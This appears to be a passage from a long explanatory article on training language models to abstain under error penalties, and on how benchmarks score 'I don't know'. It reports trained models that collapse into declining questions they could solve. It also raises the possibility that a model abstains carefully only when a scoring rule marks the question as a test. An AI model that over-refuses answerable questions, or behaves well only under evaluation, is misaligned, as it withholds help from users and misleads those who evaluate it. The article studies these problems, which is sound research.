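This would do little harm if each question had its own v, because training would then raise v where answering improves the expected score and lower it elsewhere. But in a real model, the questions share most of the parameters that determine v. Suppose the penalty is 3 and a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions and a 20% chance on each of another 60. Answering gains an average of 0.6 points on each of the 40 and loses an average of 2.2 on each of the 60. Answering all 100 therefore scores an average of −1.08 per question, and the quickest way to improve the score is to answer less often on every question.

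As the answer rate falls, the average score rises from −1.08 towards 0, so the model appears to be improving. Answering only the 40 good questions would score 0.24, but by the time the model could learn to tell them from the rest, it may answer so rarely that training provides little signal. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. The model can eventually escape this near-total abstention, but doing so may take an extremely long time.

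In the class of models they analyse, collapse requires that answering everything loses points on average, that the questions share a bounded confidence signal, and that abstaining is an action the model chooses during training. Their proofs cover simplified models and, as they note, do not cover ordinary transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They also ran the training on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Within ten updates, it stopped answering questions that it could still solve, and the measured effect of both the reward and the anchor on the model was zero. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model later escaped collapse.

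The puzzle results partly fit this account. The λ = 10 model nearly stopped answering and then recovered, while the λ = 20 model had not recovered when training ended at step 312. However, Mohamadi and colleagues had switched the KL anchor off in those runs, so the fading reward signal would have to explain the collapse without the anchor. Models also don't always collapse when answering everything would lose points. On MATH, a model with about 88% accuracy would lose points by answering every problem at λ = 10, where the threshold is 91%, but the specialist for that penalty still answered two thirds of the problems.

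### One model that reads the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single MATH model on penalties drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, with the penalty stated in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose with each increase in the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points in total, compared with a 34-point range across the separate specialist models.

A model can do fairly well in this training without reading the penalty. The average of the five penalties is 3.6, so a model that ignores the number in its prompt has an expected reward of

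share right − 3.6 × share wrong.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with a reward that used a fixed penalty of 3.6, and it scored slightly higher than the model that was told the penalty. They suggest that the changing penalties acted partly as noise during training.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the two Wu teams mentioned earlier, got a worse result with a similar method in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each training question, they drew a threshold t between 0 and 1, stated it and the matching penalty of t/(1 − t) in the prompt, and used that penalty in the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

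The trained model abstained at about the same rate whatever the threshold in the prompt. It also declined too many questions at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues concluded that mixing thresholds made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy. They describe these experiments as preliminary, and their plots end at 60 training steps.

### Keeping the penalty in the training signal

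*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training failed for a more specific reason. Wu and colleagues had used GRPO, a common algorithm that compares a group of replies to the same question. It takes each reply's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that reply.

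Suppose a model writes eight replies to a question, of which two are wrong answers and six are abstentions. Each wrong answer earns a reward of −1 at λ = 1 and −9 at λ = 9, while each abstention earns 0 in both cases. After subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73 and each abstention has +0.58 at either penalty. The advantages are the same because raising λ from 1 to 9 multiplies both the rewards and their standard deviation by nine.

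This cancellation occurs in every group with only two kinds of outcome. If all eight replies have the same outcome, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only when a group contains at least one right answer, one wrong answer and one abstention. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare in their runs and became rarer as training went on.

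Che and colleagues found a related distortion in models that seldom answer. When only one reply in a group of eight is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty. Training then encourages answering whenever the chance of being right is above one half, so a model told to answer only when it is 90% sure would be trained to answer when it is 60% sure.

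He and colleagues' method, RLEC, still subtracts the average but no longer divides by the standard deviation. That creates another problem, because the penalty at a threshold of 0.99 is 99 points, and a few such errors could swamp everything else in an update. They therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, where b is a number that they control:

| | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
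| b = 0 | 1 | 0 | −t/(1 − t) |
| b = 1 | 1 − t | 0 | −t |

At any one threshold, all three rewards are multiplied by the same positive factor, so the rule for when to answer stays the same. With b = 1, the model never loses more than one point for an error. But keeping b at 1 throughout training made it harder for the model to learn when to abstain, so He and colleagues raised b gradually from 0 to 1.

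They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 15,000 maths problems and 15,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They tested the models on eight sets of questions in maths, science and general knowledge. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4B model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A model they trained with Wu and colleagues' method hardly changed over the same range.

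This is the clearest case so far of training that makes one model respond to a stated threshold, but the model still answers too often when the threshold is high. Scaled to 100 questions, its averages are about 55 right and 26 wrong answers at t = 0.1, and about 41 right and 10 wrong at t = 0.9. Slightly under half of the answers it drops are right, which is consistent with the rule. But more than 90% of the answers it keeps at t = 0.9 should be right, and only 81% are. At the matching penalty of 9, it scores roughly −0.5 points per question, which is much better than the −1.8 it would score by answering as it did at t = 0.1, but worse than always abstaining, which scores 0.

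The test thresholds had also appeared in training. He and colleagues set t to 0 for 10% of the training examples and otherwise drew it from 0 to 0.9, rounded to two decimal places. With 30,000 examples, each value would have come up about 300 times. The results at 0.1, 0.2 and so on to 0.9 therefore show that the behaviour carries over to new questions, including science questions unlike those in training, but not whether the model would follow a threshold of 0.95 or 0.99.

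Division by the standard deviation can't fully explain the earlier failures. Mohamadi and colleagues trained the model that was told the penalty with Dr.GRPO, a variant that omits this division, and it still responded only weakly. Large penalties may have dominated its updates, a problem that RLEC's scaling addresses. Its training also included only five penalties and only maths problems. Adding the scaling to Mohamadi and colleagues' set-up, with no other changes, would show how much the scaling matters.

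### Training the confidence figure instead

After their first method failed, Wu and colleagues stopped stating the threshold in the prompt. They trained the model to give an answer with a confidence, p, and applied the threshold afterwards. The reward is what the answer would have earned, averaged over all thresholds, on a scale from −1 to +1. It equals 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. Like BAS and the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule.

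Wu and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing the ratio of right to wrong answers across all thresholds with the ratio when the model answers everything. On BeyondAIME, a hard maths set, the logarithm of this improvement was 0.806 for their 4B model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio grew by a factor of about 2.2 for the 4B model and about 1.2 for GPT-5. This measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a model can do well on it while getting fewer questions right.

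Che and colleagues recommend the same change to repair collapse. Their model must always answer and report a confidence, c, so it cannot collapse into abstaining. They reward correct answers and add a Brier score for the confidence. If an answer is right with probability q, the slope of the expected Brier reward with respect to c is 2(q − c). At c = 0 and q = 0.6, the slope is 1.2, so training still strongly pushes a model that reports zero confidence to report more. In their experiments, this training raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

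The repair prevents collapse by having a program apply the threshold instead of leaving the decision to the model, as with the external thresholds described earlier. The model therefore still has not learned to follow a penalty.

It may also lower the score when the penalty is high. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their MATH specialists with RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues that trains a model to state its confidence. They applied the threshold λ/(1 + λ) to that confidence. The table shows percentages of problems.

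| Penalty (λ) | RLCR right | RLCR wrong | Specialist right | Specialist wrong | Specialist's advantage (points per 100 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 | 11.3 | 88.5 | 11.4 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 87.3 | 7.4 | 87.6 | 6.3 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9 | 5.8 | 85.8 | 6.1 | +4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9 | 5.8 | 81.8 | 5.2 | +4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7 | 2.6 | 62.9 | 2.8 | +18.6 |

The two methods made almost the same number of errors at λ = 10, but the specialist answered far more problems correctly. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that a model can use its limited capacity better when it learns one decision directly than when it must learn a confidence score that works at every threshold.

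Poor calibration explains part of the gap. When λ rose from 5 to 10, the confidence threshold rose from 0.83 to 0.91, and RLCR gave 38.2 fewer right answers and 3.2 fewer wrong ones per 100 problems. The answers it withheld were right 92% of the time, so it should have kept them even at λ = 10. If the program had left the threshold at 0.83, RLCR would have scored 22.9 points per 100 problems at λ = 10 instead of 16.7, and the specialist's advantage would have shrunk to about 12. Recalibrating the confidence might recover about a third of the difference. The comparison is also between one model and five separately trained ones.

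### Training on examples of the right decision

Moon fine-tuned the released OLMo 3 7B without rewards, using examples of the decision he wanted it to make on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. For each question, he already had P(True), recalibrated into a probability that the model's answer was correct. In the training examples, the model always answered when the prompt contained no rule or told it never to abstain. At thresholds of t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, it answered if the probability was above the threshold and otherwise replied "I don't know". He then tested it on 1,000 new questions, at those two thresholds and at three not used in training (0.3, 0.6 and 0.75).

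Averaged over three training runs, the model answered 31% of the questions at t = 0.5. It answered only 17% at the easier, unseen threshold of 0.3, where it should have answered at least as many as at 0.5. It answered 4% at 0.6, 1% at 0.75 and none at 0.9. At 0.75 it scored 0.004 points per question on the penalty scale, which Moon could not distinguish from always abstaining. An external threshold on the original model's recalibrated P(True) scored 0.036.

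Training on only two thresholds may be part of the problem. At t = 0.9, only 3.3% of the questions had an answer as their target, so the model could learn little more from those examples than to always abstain. It may have treated unfamiliar thresholds as more like 0.9 than 0.5.

Moon therefore trained another version on four thresholds (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). This version answered 64% of the questions at t = 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. The share of questions with reversals fell from 14.6% to 0.1%. At thresholds not used in training, the model scored higher than it would have by always abstaining at t = 0.4 (by 0.084 points) and 0.6 (by 0.048), but not at 0.75.

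The trained model still failed a test that Moon had fixed before the run. He compared its decisions with those of the external threshold, which had supplied its training targets. If the model had learned to interpolate, its decisions at 0.6 should have matched the external threshold's decisions at 0.6 better than those at 0.5 or 0.7. They did not, and the other unseen thresholds gave the same result. The test is strict because a model could fail it while following the stated threshold, if it used a different estimate of its own accuracy. The improvement comes from a single training run with 50% more examples, so the extra examples could explain some of it.

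Changes in wording easily disrupted both versions. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, coverage at t = 0.75 rose from 1% to 93–94% in the version with two trained thresholds and reached 93% in the version with four. When he stated the rule as lost points, with penalties equivalent to thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8, the two-threshold version answered 32–42% of the questions and did not answer fewer as the penalty grew. It had learned to respond to particular wording and could not apply the same threshold when it was worded differently.

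### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A trained model, like an untrained one, may choose well only because it recognises hard questions. Moon tested this by comparing the version with two trained thresholds with three other ways of choosing the same number of questions:

- A formula that used only surface features, such as the type of fact and the popularity of its subject.
- The average accuracy of the other models in his study on each question.
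- The decisions of an OLMo 3 model that he trained in the same way, but on labels showing which questions a different model was likely to get right.

The trained model chose better than the formula, but no better than either of the others. Training on labels about its own accuracy therefore had no detectable advantage over training on another model's labels. Moon concluded, by a criterion he had set in advance, that the model had learned which questions are difficult in general, which he does not call self-knowledge.

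Qwen2.5-7B did better than OLMo 3 with the same training. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, its score rose from −0.054 to +0.088 points per question. Training it on labels of its own accuracy also led to better choices than training it on another model's labels, by 0.020 (lower 95% bound 0.011), so it seems to have learned something specific to itself. Qwen may have done better than OLMo 3 because its training included many more examples of when to answer under a strict threshold. At t = 0.9, the target was an answer for 29% of its training questions, compared with 3.3% for OLMo 3. This result comes from one training run and 500 test questions.

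Moon also trained both models to state the recalibrated probability as their confidence. In two of three runs, OLMo 3 learned to state 29% for about 99% of its answers, so its stated confidence was useless for choosing between them. Qwen2.5-7B learned to state 14 different values. Applying an external threshold of 0.75 to its stated confidence gave a score of +0.074, close to the +0.088 it scored when it decided for itself whether to answer.

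## Should benchmarks penalise confident errors, and tell the model so?

Training can make a model abstain more, but a developer has little reason to do this if the model then scores worse on public benchmarks. Most benchmarks count only right answers, so a model that declines to answer doubtful questions can rank below one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues want the most popular benchmarks to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model the size of the deduction. The case for the deduction is strong, but telling the model its size helps only if the model can use that number, and many of the models tested so far use it poorly.

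### Why accuracy favours guessing

Accuracy scoring is the λ = 0 case, in which a guess never scores worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove in their 2025 preprint that the best guess scores better on average than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the question. This is because at least one answer must have some chance of being right if the list of plausible answers is finite and contains a right one. The proof also covers models that can search the web, because they still have to guess or abstain when the search finds nothing conclusive.

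In OpenAI's blog post about the preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The first three rows of the table give their figures, and the scores are calculated from them.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Score per question at λ = 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Score per question at λ = 1 | −0.04 | −0.51 |
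| Score per question at λ = 3 | −0.56 | −2.01 |

The older model, o4-mini, answered two percentage points more of the questions correctly than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher. But it was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so at λ = 1 it would have scored slightly higher by declining them all.

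Researchers have already published many tests for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more won't fix the incentive to guess. They contrast hallucination with a model's habit of opening replies with "Certainly". One test can discourage that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's other scores. Abstaining, however, lowers its score on every benchmark that counts only right answers, so a developer who improves a model's score on one hallucination test may lower its scores on many other benchmarks.

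### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Eight came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Nine of the ten mark each item only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

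The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3–4, and a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations gets 5–6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and abstention would hardly make sense in some of them. IFEval, for example, includes tasks such as writing a summary of at least 300 words without commas. The survey is good evidence that the main benchmarks don't reward abstention, but weaker evidence that each of them encourages models to invent facts.

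A more recent index looks similar. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, includes nine evaluations in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index. Only one of them, AA-Omniscience, explicitly scores an abstention above a wrong answer, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The index also includes a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, which asks the model for a confidence figure but counts only right answers in its score.

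The argument's remaining step is that benchmark scores steer development. As evidence, Kalai and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI report results on several of the ten benchmarks when they release models. This shows that developers care about the scores, but not that they would train models differently if the scoring changed.

Training experiments provide some of the missing evidence. Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle-solving model made far fewer errors when its training reward included a penalty. In a talk on Kalai and colleagues' work, co-author Santosh Vempala cited an OpenAI technical report in which a model was well calibrated after its initial training on text but less so after later training. That fits the argument, although the later training changes much more than the reward for guessing.

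### Deducting points and announcing the deduction

A benchmark can penalise errors without telling the model. Its rubric is then closed, like that of an ordinary accuracy test that doesn't disclose its scoring. A benchmark with an open rubric discloses the penalty, either in the question or in the system message (the instructions a model receives before a conversation).

With a closed rubric, a model has to assume a penalty. If it assumes λ = 1 on the four questions from the first worked example, where its credences are 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, it answers the first three. If the grader then uses λ = 9, the model's expected total is 0.5 − 1 − 3 = −3.5, compared with 0.5 for answering only the first question. A model that assumes λ = 9 answers only the first question, so if the grader uses λ = 1, its expected total is 0.9 instead of 1.7.

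No fixed choice of which questions to answer is best at both penalties, but a model that knows the penalty can make the best choice each time. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that with open rubrics, one model could be the best at every threshold. They also expect developers to accept a penalty more readily if the question states it, just as students might complain less about an exam that warned them it would deduct marks.

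If a benchmark penalises errors without telling the model, the score shows how well the model's usual behaviour would do in a setting where errors matter. Stating the penalty also tests whether the model can adjust that behaviour. A benchmark could report both scores, and the difference between them would show how much the model gains from being told.

Kalai and colleagues want models to show "behavioral calibration", which means giving the most useful response that the model is at least t confident in, for each stated threshold t. (One sentence in the preprint mistakenly has the model say "I don't know" when its probability of being correct is above the target, rather than below it.) An examiner can check for behavioral calibration by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence.

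The definition of behavioural calibration also allows less specific answers. A model that is 40% sure of a birthday and 95% sure of the season could give the date at t = 0.3 and reply "sometime in autumn" at t = 0.9. A benchmark that accepts only an exact date gives the second reply no credit, so it can't fully test behavioural calibration.

### How the rubric changes the verdict on a safeguard

Scoring rules also affect which safeguards look worthwhile. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues evaluated a consistency check for reducing hallucinations. Such checks generally compare a model's answers to the same or related questions and treat disagreement as a sign of error. The check lowered accuracy under a closed rubric, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it, but it raised the score at every penalty under an open rubric.

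The reversal follows from the scoring rule. If a safeguard withholds R right answers and W wrong ones, it changes the total score by

λW − R.

When wrong answers carry no penalty (λ = 0), a check that withholds some of a model's answers can lower the score but not raise it. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the check withholds 5 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, but the total score rises by 10 points if each wrong answer loses one point (λ = 1) and by 40 if each loses three (λ = 3).

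At a high penalty, the score can rise like this even if the check cannot detect errors. Withholding 20 of the same model's answers at random would remove about 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The total would fall by 4 points at λ = 1 but rise by 12 at λ = 3. For a model that is right more often than wrong, a gain at λ = 1 is therefore better evidence that a safeguard can detect errors than a larger gain at λ = 9.

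### Penalties in human exams

Exams for people have used these rules for decades. Besides the JEE, NEET and old SAT, Kalai and colleagues mention India's GATE exam, the American Mathematics Competitions and earlier versions of the AP and GRE tests as having penalised wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks.

A common rule for a question with k options deducts 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer. A blind guess is right with probability 1/k, so its expected score is

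1/k − ((k − 1)/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 0.

With four options, the penalty is one third of a point and the threshold is (1/3)/(4/3) = 0.25. This penalty is very mild. A student who can rule out one option has a one in three chance of guessing correctly among the others, so guessing raises their expected score.

Under this rule, abstaining never raises a test-taker's expected score. The probabilities of the k options add up to 1, so the most likely option has a probability of at least 1/k, which is the threshold for answering. The rule makes blind guessing worthless on average, but gives no reason to withhold an answer that is probably wrong. To discourage answers from a model that is less than 75% sure, a benchmark needs a penalty of 3, nine times the usual deduction on a four-option question.

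Confidence-based marking, developed by Tony Gardner-Medwin, requires an answer and one of three confidence levels. The table uses the points listed in *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which tests exam scoring rules on language models. The last three columns show the expected score at different credences.

| Level | Right | Wrong | Expected score | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
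| Low | +1 | 0 | c | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Medium | +2 | −2 | 4c − 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| High | +3 | −6 | 9c − 6 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

Medium has a higher expected score than low when 4c − 2 > c, or c > 2/3 (about 0.67). High has a higher expected score than medium when 9c − 6 > 4c − 2, or c > 0.80. Moving from low to medium gains one extra point if the answer is right and loses two if it is wrong, the same trade-off as answering instead of abstaining under a penalty of λ = 2. Moving from medium to high gains one and loses four, as at λ = 4.

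If the test-taker follows the rule, one reply therefore shows which of three ranges its credence falls in. The scheme also punishes overconfidence. A model that always chose the high level would score less than one that always chose the low level, unless it was right at least 75% of the time. However, the scheme never gives a reason to abstain, because an answer at the low level can't lose points.

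### What happened when models took such tests

*Check The Scoreboard* tested these and other schemes on 31 models, using questions from ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects). Rankings under the 1/(k − 1) penalty and confidence-based marking were close to rankings by accuracy. Rankings changed more under schemes in which models had to eliminate wrong options, assign a probability to every option or try again after a mistake. These changes were also larger than those caused by rewording the ordinary prompt.

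The small effect of the penalty does not show that penalties are pointless. If no model abstains and accuracy is a, the score under the 1/(k − 1) rule is (ka − 1)/(k − 1), which ranks the models exactly as accuracy does. Abstaining never helps under this rule, so the best response is to answer every question, and the closer models come to doing that, the less the rule can change their ranking. A penalty of 3 or 9 could change it much more.

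GPT models rarely abstained, while Command-R+, an older open model from Cohere, often did. The penalty was mild enough that the GPT models were right to keep answering even when unsure, which is the opposite of how this difference is usually read. Command-R+ could at best break even by declining a question, and it lost expected points whenever it had any idea of the answer.

Nearly all the models were more cautious on harder material. They seldom abstained and usually stated high confidence on ARC and MMLU, but not on SuperGPQA. The paper interprets this as some awareness of difficulty. It does not show that models adjust to a stated penalty, because the experiment set the penalty only by the number of options and did not vary it separately.

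### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applies a heavier penalty. The original version had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. A partly correct answer, such as "25" when the correct answer is 24.8, also scores 0. The index is the average score multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

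The penalty is λ = 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The prompt in the 2025 paper includes neither the penalty nor this threshold. It tells the model to make clear if it doesn't know, and adds that doing so is better than giving a wrong answer, without saying how much better. A model that is 60% sure should answer under the scoring rule, but could reasonably decline after reading the prompt.

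Only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, answering 36% of questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. GPT-5 at high reasoning answered more questions correctly (39%), but its score works out at about −10 because it got about 49% wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but still scored higher than GPT-5 because it declined to answer far more often.

Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions in a different mix, so its scores can't be compared with those from the original version. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the leaderboard with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, 68%, but the published figures imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

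Those two models would swap ranks if the penalty for an error were less than about half a point. At λ = 9, the same answers would give Gemini about +0.2 points per question and Fable about −1.3. Either model might have answered differently if the prompt had stated that penalty, so these scores don't predict how the models would perform under it. They still show that the choice of penalty can change which model ranks higher when a benchmark scores a fixed set of answers.

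### A penalty that no prompt could state

Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight to accuracy and a 5% weight to the non-hallucination rate, rather than using this net score. The non-hallucination rate is 1 minus the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined.

This combination has no single break-even point. Suppose a model has accuracy A and hallucination rate H, and considers answering one more of the questions it now declines. Answering raises its expected index score only if its credence is above

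1/(2(1 − A) + 1 − H).

The threshold is 0.67 when A and H are both 0.5, and 0.48 when A is 0.2 and H is still 0.5. For Claude Fable 5.1, with A = 0.68 and H of about 0.69, the formula gives a threshold slightly above 1, so replacing an abstention with a correct answer would slightly lower its index score. The extra correct answer would raise accuracy, but it would also remove a question from the group used to calculate the hallucination rate, so the existing errors would make up a larger share of that group.

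An earlier version of the index weighted the two components equally, at 6.25% each, according to VentureBeat. With those weights, the threshold was even higher, at 1 for the model with A = 0.5 and H = 0.5. These effects are small, and they don't make the components misleading as descriptions of a model. But a benchmark can't state the penalty for an error in its prompt if that penalty depends on all the model's other answers. It could state the net score's penalty, which is always one point.

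A few other Artificial Analysis tests score errors differently. The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, for example, gives no credit for a task if the work contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is. But a failed attempt scores no lower than no attempt, so a model can't improve its score by abstaining, even when it is likely to fail.

### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Any single penalty will be wrong for some uses. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, which varies with the problem, the application and the user. But they argue that a stated threshold allows objective grading even if the examiner picked it at random, because every model faces the same known rule.

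The reply works for individual questions, but leaderboards usually combine results into one number, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give λ = 1 and λ = 9. Publishing a separate score for each penalty avoids this choice and lets readers use the score whose penalty best matches their own situation.

Open rubrics also introduce a new source of error. Moon found that small models are sensitive to wording. If frontier models are even somewhat sensitive to it, an open-rubric benchmark will partly measure how well its wording suits each model. Such a benchmark should use several wordings and report how much the scores differ between them.

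### Does a penalty reward models that refuse everything?

A model that declined every question in the original AA-Omniscience would have scored 0 and placed fourth of 36. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could cut the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point. A model that answers everything with 50% accuracy would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that declines everything would still score 0.

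A silent model ranks high because the rule penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, and 33 models gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones on these questions. Its rank is therefore not a flaw in the scoring. Reducing the penalty would make the ranking look more sensible by lowering the threshold to one third, but the size of the penalty is a choice about how much errors matter.

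Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%, so none refused everything. A benchmark becomes more vulnerable to blanket refusal if developers train directly on its rule, since heavy penalties led one of Mohamadi and colleagues' models to abstain on every question. Reporting coverage next to the score would expose such a model. Including questions with a stated penalty of zero would also expose it, because it would earn nothing on questions where a guess could only help its score.

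The hallucination rate alone offers much weaker protection, since a model that refuses every question gets a perfect 0%. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but is not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

### Would models become less helpful?

Artificial Analysis says in its post announcing the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark (2025) that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail can be useful in other tasks, such as writing new software features. A programmer can run doubtful code and discard it if it fails, but a reader may have no quick way to check an invented legal citation.

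Stating the penalty partly answers this objection. A benchmark for brainstorming or code could set the penalty at λ = 0 and tell the model to make its best guess, while one for drug doses could set it at λ = 9. A hidden penalty doesn't allow this flexibility and might teach a model to be cautious everywhere.

Caution can still lose a model many right answers. The loss was small on SimpleQA, where GPT-5-thinking-mini was right only two percentage points less often than o4-mini. But the maths model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 10 gave over a quarter fewer right answers than the one they trained without a penalty. That loss may be justified where errors are as harmful as the penalty implies, but a developer should expect some loss.

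Three-way scoring also ignores several helpful replies, such as asking what the user meant, leaving out a doubtful detail or giving a range. Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" form a "false trichotomy", which treats all errors as equally serious, but they defend it as an improvement on scoring that recognises only right and wrong. *Check The Scoreboard* offers elimination scoring as one possible extension for multiple-choice questions. This method gives partial credit for options the model correctly rules out.

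User preferences don't show how much caution is best. That paper compared scoring schemes by how well they predicted which models users preferred on LLM Arena, a site where people vote between replies. The best predictor was most often a scheme that let models keep trying until they found the right answer. This scheme rewards recovery from mistakes, which neither accuracy nor an error penalty measures. Users may also fail to notice a confident error, so their votes are a poor guide to how much harm it does.

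### Will careful test-takers be careful elsewhere?

A model could learn to abstain only when it sees a scoring rule. Open rubrics make this easier because the stated penalty marks the question as a test. Most users never state a penalty, and Moon's models abstained much less when the prompt contained no rule, so a good score under an open rubric may not reflect how the model behaves for ordinary users.

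A company that deploys a model could put the threshold in the system message, as Kalai and colleagues' proposal allows. That would help only if the model applied the threshold throughout a conversation. There is reason to doubt that it would, because a request for brevity easily undid Moon's training of OLMo 3.

Real conversations also produce errors that short factual questions miss. HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, has 950 initial questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more from a simulated user. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it, while GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38% with search.

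In the research questions, web search reduced the rate at which Opus cited nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%, and the rate at which it made claims the cited source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. Reasoning models wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

HalluHard did not test whether penalties on short questions reduce such errors, so it can't show that the benefit fails to carry over. It does show that a useful penalty would have to affect which claims a model includes in a long answer, where a single "I don't know" is rarely the right alternative. A benchmark could apply the same arithmetic by adding a point for each supported claim and deducting λ for each false one, though it would also need to stop models from gaining points with trivial claims. Researchers could test directly whether the benefit carries over by training one model with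 penalties on short questions and an otherwise identical one without them, then comparing their errors in conversations that never mention scoring.

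## What do these results show about whether models have degrees of belief?

A model can pass or fail the checks on threshold compliance whether or not it has degrees of belief, because the checks measure only its behavior. Researchers often go further and say that a model is, for example, 80% sure of an answer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists generally mean such claims literally, as descriptions of the same kind of mental state that people have. They think language models plausibly have such states but found the evidence inconclusive.

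Experiments with stated penalties may add to that evidence. An agent with a fixed credence answers a question until the penalty exceeds the odds it gives its answer, then abstains at all higher penalties. Choices that follow this pattern seem to be evidence that a model has a credence, and choices that don't seem to be evidence that it lacks one. Both inferences depend on what the model values and on what else could produce the same choices.

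### Belief revealed in choice

The inference from choice to belief goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. His essay "Truth and Probability" gave subjective probability a psychological reading. "Probability and Partial Belief", a postscript from 1929, instead treats it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the values a person puts on the possible outcomes, weighted by the person's degrees of belief in them.

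The statistician L. J. Savage later proved a theorem for recovering credences from choices. In Keeling and Street's summary, an act assigns an outcome to each way the world might be. For example, answering that a bridge opened in 1932 might earn 1 point if that is right and lose 3 if it is wrong. The theorem covers agents whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity (if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). Such an agent's choices fit exactly one set of credences, together with utilities that are fixed except for their zero point and unit.

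According to the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, rational decision makers merely act as if they maximise expected utility. The theorem doesn't require them to calculate anything, so a model that never writes out an expected value could still qualify as rational in this sense.

Philosophers disagree about what the recovered number is. Behaviourists regard a credence as a convenient summary of an agent's choices, while mentalists regard it as a real state that helps to cause them. Keeling and Street argue that claims about language models' credences are mentalist, partly because researchers usually support them with reported confidence or repeated answers instead of consistent choices. The right pattern of responses to penalties would be enough for a credence on the behaviourist view, but only a sign of one on the mentalist view.

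### Different beliefs behind the same choices

A model's answers and abstentions depend on its utilities as well as its credence. Suppose an agent gives each lost point w times the weight of a gained point. It then answers when c is greater than wλ(1 − c), that is, when

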